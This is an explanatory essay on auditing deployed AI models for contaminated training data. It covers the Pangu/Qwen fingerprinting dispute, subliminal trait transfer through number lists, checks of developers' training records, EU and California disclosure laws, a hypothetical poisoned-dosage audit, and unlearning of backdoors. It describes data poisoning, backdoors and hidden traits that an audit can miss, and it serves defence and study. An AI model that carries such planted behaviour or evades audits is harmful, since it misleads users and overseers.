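On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. A few days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

The accusation appeared in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The group measured how widely the weights in four attention matrices varied within each layer, and plotted the results as curves from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. zhangxinyue (2025) reported in TMTPost that the group had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code.

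Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Decoder reported that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own hardware, and that HonestAGI's analysis was no longer on GitHub but was still available in a web archive. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. The copyright notice fits that account, since a developer can reuse code without reusing weights.

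Bin Adil and Aamir object that people argued over the bare figure of 0.927 for days before anyone showed it against the range for unrelated models, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The range was also poorly measured, because twelve models make only 66 pairs, many of them from the same families. Correlations between Qwen models reached 0.9, so 0.927 was not far outside the range. When comparing models of different depths, the group also assumed that the curves change smoothly from layer to layer. If they do, neighbouring points are not independent evidence, and high correlations can arise by chance more easily than they would if each layer were independent.

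Zhang and Goldstein later found that the method classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships. But LeaFBench lacks some kinds of descent, including enlarged models, and HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had enlarged Qwen. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin".

The correlation is a good reason to suspect a connection, but HonestAGI did not show how often unrelated models would have a correlation that high. Both models' weights have been public, so researchers could run a test with a known false positive rate, which would be better evidence.

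### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Distillation can pass on a trait that nobody can see in the data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure much like the German number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, keep only the answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on them. When asked about its favourite animal, the student then chooses cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a starting model.

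Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. When they used Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When they removed it for testing, the share never exceeded about 13%.

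This is good evidence about the small open models they studied. But Cloud and colleagues also reliably found the effect in OpenAI models that they fine-tuned through the company's service, and OpenAI has not published how that service works. A fragile trait can also be harder to audit. An auditor who tested the wolf-loving student without its usual prompt would probably have missed the preference.

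A filter that checks only content cannot solve this problem. The filter in these experiments already removed everything except numbers, so a stricter ban on words about animals would have removed nothing more. An auditor would need to know which model generated the data and whether that model shares an ancestor with the student. If the records are missing, a lineage test may show whether the two are related. It would not reveal the trait, because the teacher here had the same weights as the student's starting model and differed only in its instructions.

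A filter with access to both models could do more. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who looked for the tokens that the teacher and student would have predicted differently. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

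## What an audit of a deployed model would require

Biologists could re-examine old work when someone had kept the frozen cells, the raw reads or a dated copy of the database. An auditor of an AI model that people already use needs similar material, and the developer usually holds most of it. A complete audit would require nine things:

1. A preserved copy of the training corpus, with a hash of every document. A few open projects publish their data, and LAION has hashes of its images from 2023. Outsiders rarely know what commercial developers have kept.
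2. Logs of the order in which the model saw the data and of what the developer filtered out. Without the filtering log, an auditor may find a document in the raw corpus that never reached the model. The developers of the Pythia models published their exact data order, but commercial developers seldom do.
3. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Developers already save these routinely in large training runs, according to Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Few publish them, and it is unclear how long they keep them.
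4. Lineage records that name the models it was built from and any models that generated its training data. These exist for some models, but they are often incomplete and nobody verifies them.
5. Controls, meaning models known to be clean and models with planted contamination, both as similar as possible to the model under audit. Researchers have made some for small open models. For the largest commercial models, only the developers could afford to.
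6. Enough access to run the tests. Anyone can examine downloadable weights, but outside auditors of a commercial service usually see only its text output.
7. A public register of contaminated corpora and models that grades the evidence for each entry and keeps withdrawn entries visible. Biologists have a register of misidentified cell lines, but there seems to be no equivalent for AI training data.
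8. A way to notify people who use the model or have built on it. A company can contact the customers of its own service, but people who download weights may leave no address.
9. A remedy, and a test to confirm that it worked. Several remedies exist, but none is both cheap and reliable.

A smaller audit can do without some of these requirements. A search of a preserved corpus can show that a document was present even if nobody saved a checkpoint. Showing that the document changed the model also requires controls and enough access to test the model.

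### Checking a developer's records

Most of these records come from the developer, who may have made mistakes or have something to hide, so an auditor also needs evidence from other sources. In a 2026 copyright case, Meta named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said the likelihood of there being only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The judge's doubt does not prove the list wrong.

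Choi and colleagues propose that the developer give a verifier a "training transcript", which consists of the data, the code and settings, and the series of checkpoints. The verifier then tests whether that data could have produced those checkpoints. Repeating the whole training run would be the most direct test, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The proposal instead relies on three checks that need less computing power.

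The first check fixes the data order before training. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes with a random number, and hashes the result. The resulting seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one document would change the seed and produce a completely different order, so a developer cannot easily swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and claim it produced the same checkpoints.

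The second check uses the model's short-term memory of its training data. For a passage *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorisation score is

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on *d*).

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.2. If the loss on a passage is 3.3 just before the model supposedly trained on it and 3.0 just after, *M* rises from −0.1 to 0.2. Choi and colleagues found that the average *M* for a segment of data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, then gradually fell. If there is no such peak, the developer probably did not train on that segment when it claimed to. The verifier can test just 1% of the data, and these new checks then take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

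This check cannot reveal data that the developer secretly added, because the verifier doesn't have that text to test. The third check can, because the verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, Choi and colleagues added extra text to one of 18 segments. The retrained weights differed from the reported ones by more than random variation would explain, even when the addition was only 5% computer code.

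Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the verifier has to choose which segments to test. If half of the 18 segments contained hidden data, retraining four at random would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If only one segment did, retraining four at random would miss it 78% of the time. A large addition to a single segment makes the weights move unusually far, which helps the verifier identify that segment, but a modest addition may not.

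Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect small additions, including those that insert backdoors, so it would probably miss the 250 documents in the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains, so nobody can fix the data order beforehand. They tested it only on language models with up to a billion parameters.

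A developer also can't fix the seed after a model has finished training. The other checks still work if the developer kept the model's checkpoints. Kuditipudi and colleagues later used the same fading memory to test finished models against a known data order, without training checkpoints.

These methods are more useful against accidental contamination than against a dishonest developer. A developer that does not know that a source is harmful has no reason to leave it out of the transcript. Once a verifier has confirmed that the transcript is broadly accurate, an auditor can search the data for that source years later.

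### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts will miss too much. With the weights, an auditor can search more efficiently for inputs that cause bad behaviour, study the model's internal activity, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also recommends giving auditors "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

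*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. An auditor can easily query a system many times, and the answers show how the system behaves, whereas records may describe it inaccurately. Black-box access also reduces some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so it doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues.

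Anthropic's blind exercise with a planted fault supports giving auditors wider access, but the later tests with an AI investigator do not show that access to the weights alone is enough. For contamination, access to the training data is probably more useful, because an auditor can search it directly for a known harmful page. The weights matter more if the records are missing or if the auditor suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger.

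### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including free and open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Providers must name large public datasets, describe their other sources, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of text their own crawlers collected, or a smaller share for small companies. They must also name any model they modified and any model on the market that they used to generate training data.

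The duty began on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers of models released before the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that if these providers no longer have some of the information, or retrieving it would be disproportionately hard, they can say so and explain why it is missing. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

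The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents, require access to a model, evaluate it and order corrections, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* reports that more than 30 companies received them.

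A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus has since changed other parts of the Act. 高 reports that it postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing a person without their consent. None of these changes concerns the training summary.

Few developers published summaries in the first months. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The Swiss Apertus models had the best summary. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the law on personal information. Summaries were hard to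 find because there is no common place to publish them. The search also took place before enforcement began, so more may have appeared since.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training data. The first deadline was 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* reproduces the text as amended in 2025. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether and why it cleaned them. The law exempts some systems, such as defence systems that only the federal government uses.

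Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries under the law, according to LawAI. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI is challenging the law in court. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. As of 28 November, the appeals court had not ruled and the law remained in force.

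### What a summary cannot reveal

Neither law requires a list of individual documents. In the EU, a developer has to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets would not have to name a dataset of 200 billion tokens. Even when it names a dataset, it does not have to list the websites in it, because the domain list covers only pages that the developer collected or had collected for it.

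The EU summary also leaves out the exact mixture of sources. It gives the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly but, according to the notice, will not check whether the model was trained on a particular work.

A recent European copyright case shows how little outsiders can establish about a model's training data. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, found nothing to support the assumption that the articles had helped train Gemini's models, but accepted that the chatbot had presumably used them to answer questions (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). A chatbot can look up a page when someone asks a question, so an answer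 based on the page does not show that the model was trained on it.

### Openness or confidential inspection

Outsiders were able to find the errors in the cancer study described earlier because its data and code were public. If access had been limited to a regulator, finding the errors would have depended on that regulator asking the right questions.

Developers cannot safely publish every training corpus. Hong and colleagues found résumés and passports in a public image dataset, and a full release of a private corpus could expose similar material. Some of the contents may be illegal to distribute, and publishing whole books or articles could infringe copyright. Attackers could also study a developer's filtering rules and write poisoned pages that pass them.

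Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Techdirt against AB 412, another Californian bill, because even the lists of copyrighted works it would require may be impossible to compile. There is no machine-readable list of works registered with the US Copyright Office, and some registered works, such as private software, are not public. This is a good objection to making developers identify the owner of every work, but it does not apply to keeping hashes, which a developer can compute without knowing who owns the works.

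Companies also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. xAI told the court that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions, which help people compare systems, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the first judge found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. Publishing a full corpus or a detailed filtering recipe would raise a more serious trade-secret concern than publishing the summaries the law requires.

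Confidential inspection is a possible compromise. Choi and colleagues suggest testing a model on a cluster that the developer and verifier both trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer would give the verifier hashes of the data and weights and supply the full files only on that cluster.

A hash tree would let a developer reveal one document from the training corpus without revealing the rest. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash remains. It publishes that final hash when it trains the model. Years later, it can prove that a document was in the corpus by showing the document and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a billion documents, that takes about 30 hashes.

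If the developer sorts the document hashes first, it can also prove that an exact copy of a document was absent by showing the two adjacent hashes that the document's hash would fall between. Neither proof covers reworded copies. The published hash does not prove that the model trained on the corpus, which would require checks like those in the training transcript.

If the inspection were confidential, the public would have to trust the inspector. Publishing the test method, its error rates and the result would let other experts judge the work without seeing the data. The AI Office can demand access for such inspections, but the rules on training summaries do not commit it to looking for contamination.

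### A harmful source found after five years

Suppose researchers released a web corpus of 200 billion tokens in 2021. In 2026 a pharmacist discovers that 2,000 pages in it, all from one health website, list a dose for a children's medicine that is ten times the safe amount. The website has since disappeared, and nobody knows whether its owner was careless or malicious.

The auditor first saves a restricted copy of the pages and their hashes, so that the evidence survives when the corpus's maintainers delete the pages. The auditor then searches every version of the corpus and every collection derived from it. The search should also cover other wordings of the false dose, since other websites may have copied the advice. For example, one derived corpus might contain 1,400 of the pages, while another contains none because its makers filtered out the whole website.

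The auditor then lists the models trained on these corpora. The auditor can find some of them in papers and model cards, and can use lineage tests to link undocumented models to documented ones. The EU summaries may not help, because developers who used a lot of other public data would not have to name a corpus of this size. Models released before August 2025 may not have a summary yet.

Developers could still say whether their stored data contains any of the 2,000 hashes, which would reveal almost nothing else about the data. The EU notice similarly recommends that providers tell people with a legitimate interest, on request, whether they trained on material from a particular domain. But answering is voluntary, and a developer that kept neither the data nor its hashes cannot answer.

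Next comes the effect on each model. The auditor turns off web search, so that the model cannot look up the answer, and asks 500 differently worded questions about the medicine. A similar model whose records show that it never saw the pages serves as a negative control. The auditor also asks both models about another medicine, for which the website gave the right dose:

| | Exposed model | Control model |
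|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers about the affected medicine | 12% | 3% |
| Dangerous answers about the other medicine | 3% | 3% |

If the answers are independent, the sampling error of the difference in the first row is about 1.6 percentage points, so a gap of 9 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The second row suggests that the exposed model is not simply worse at medical questions.

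The two models may still differ in other ways, and the exposed one may have learned the false, dangerous dose elsewhere. To test whether the pages can cause the error, the auditor could train two copies of a small model, one with the pages and one without. If only the first copy learns the false dose, the pages can cause the error, although a larger model might respond differently.

Even if none of the 500 answers were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3/*n*. At that rate, a million such questions a year would produce about 6,000 dangerous answers. The test would also miss a planted backdoor if none of the questions contained its trigger.

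### Ways to repair the model

Retraining from scratch without the pages is the most reliable remedy and usually the most expensive. Restarting from a saved checkpoint is seldom much cheaper. If the 2,000 pages were spread at random through the training data, the first would appear on average after 0.05% of the run, so even an early checkpoint would be contaminated. A restart saves money only if the pages entered late, for instance in a final training stage with its own data. Retraining fails if another source in the corpus makes the same false claim.

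Further training on correct information takes less compute than retraining from scratch and can quickly fix a simple factual error. But the model may answer familiar questions correctly and still give the false dose in response to others. The effect on hidden behaviour also varies. Extra clean data weakened a backdoor in one of the experiments described earlier and strengthened the poison in another. The auditor therefore has to repeat the tests with new questions after the further training.

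An output filter checks the model's answers and blocks those that contain the dangerous dose. A company can add one to its own service within hours, without changing the weights. The filter may miss an answer that gives the dose in different units or spreads it over several steps. It also does not protect people who run a downloaded copy, unless they install the filter themselves.

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. This would be ideal for the health website, where the auditor knows exactly which pages to remove. But *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term, points out that a model can stop reproducing a text while still showing its effects. Poisoned data makes a good test of this, since its purpose is to change behaviour. In work the critique cites, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tested existing unlearning methods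 on several kinds of poison and model. The methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour, even though the researchers had identified exactly which samples were poisoned.

Other work is more encouraging. *DUP* (2025) presents a method that looks for poisoned samples by the unusual internal activity they cause in a language model, then trains a small set of added weights to remove the backdoor. The paper reports that this works better than other defences on several models and attacks, including attacks designed to evade it, and preserves the model's ordinary performance. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that leading methods had failed to remove poisoning, and proposes a new one for models that link images and text.

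Unlearning has succeeded on backdoors that researchers planted themselves, so they could test the repaired model with the real trigger. An auditor dealing with an unknown backdoor has no trigger to test with. Unlearning is worth trying when the harmful data is known, but the repaired model needs the same tests as one repaired by further training.

### Whether to warn, repair or withdraw

The decision depends on how strong the evidence is, how serious the harm could be, and whether the developer still controls the copies. In the example, an overdose could kill a child, so the auditor should warn people before every question is settled. Suppose the audit covered five models:

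| Model | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A, a chat service | Trained on the pages; 12% of answers dangerous | Filter answers at once, tell customers, repair and retest |
| B, downloadable | Same as A | Warn users, stop ordinary downloads, publish a repaired version |
| C, fine-tuned from B | No dangerous answers in 500 | Warn its makers and users; keep it available and test further |
| D, trained on a filtered corpus | Logs show that the filter removed the website | No warning; publish the reason |
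| E, no training records | 3% of answers dangerous, the same as the control | Mark as unresolved and ask the developer to check the hashes |

Model C inherited weights from a contaminated model, but it may no longer have the fault. Withdrawing it would disrupt everyone who relies on it, and the evidence of harm is weak. Model E may also be contaminated, and its 3% error rate may need fixing whatever the cause.

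If a developer refused to act, a regulator could force it to. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September 2026 that in extreme cases the EU can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall can stop a company from offering a model, but it cannot delete the copies on private computers. For model B, the warning therefore has to reach the people who downloaded it and the developers of models built from it. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, but it is for their complaints about those developers.

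The public register should state how the auditor reached each conclusion. It should grade exposure and effect separately, because a match in the preserved corpus is better evidence that the model trained on the pages, while a suspicious pattern in its answers is better evidence of harm. If model E's developer later proves that it never used the pages, the register's maintainers should withdraw the entry but keep the explanation.

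The old version of model B should remain available to researchers under its original identifier, as replaced records do in the DNA archives. Otherwise nobody could recheck the audit or work out which earlier studies relied on the faulty model.
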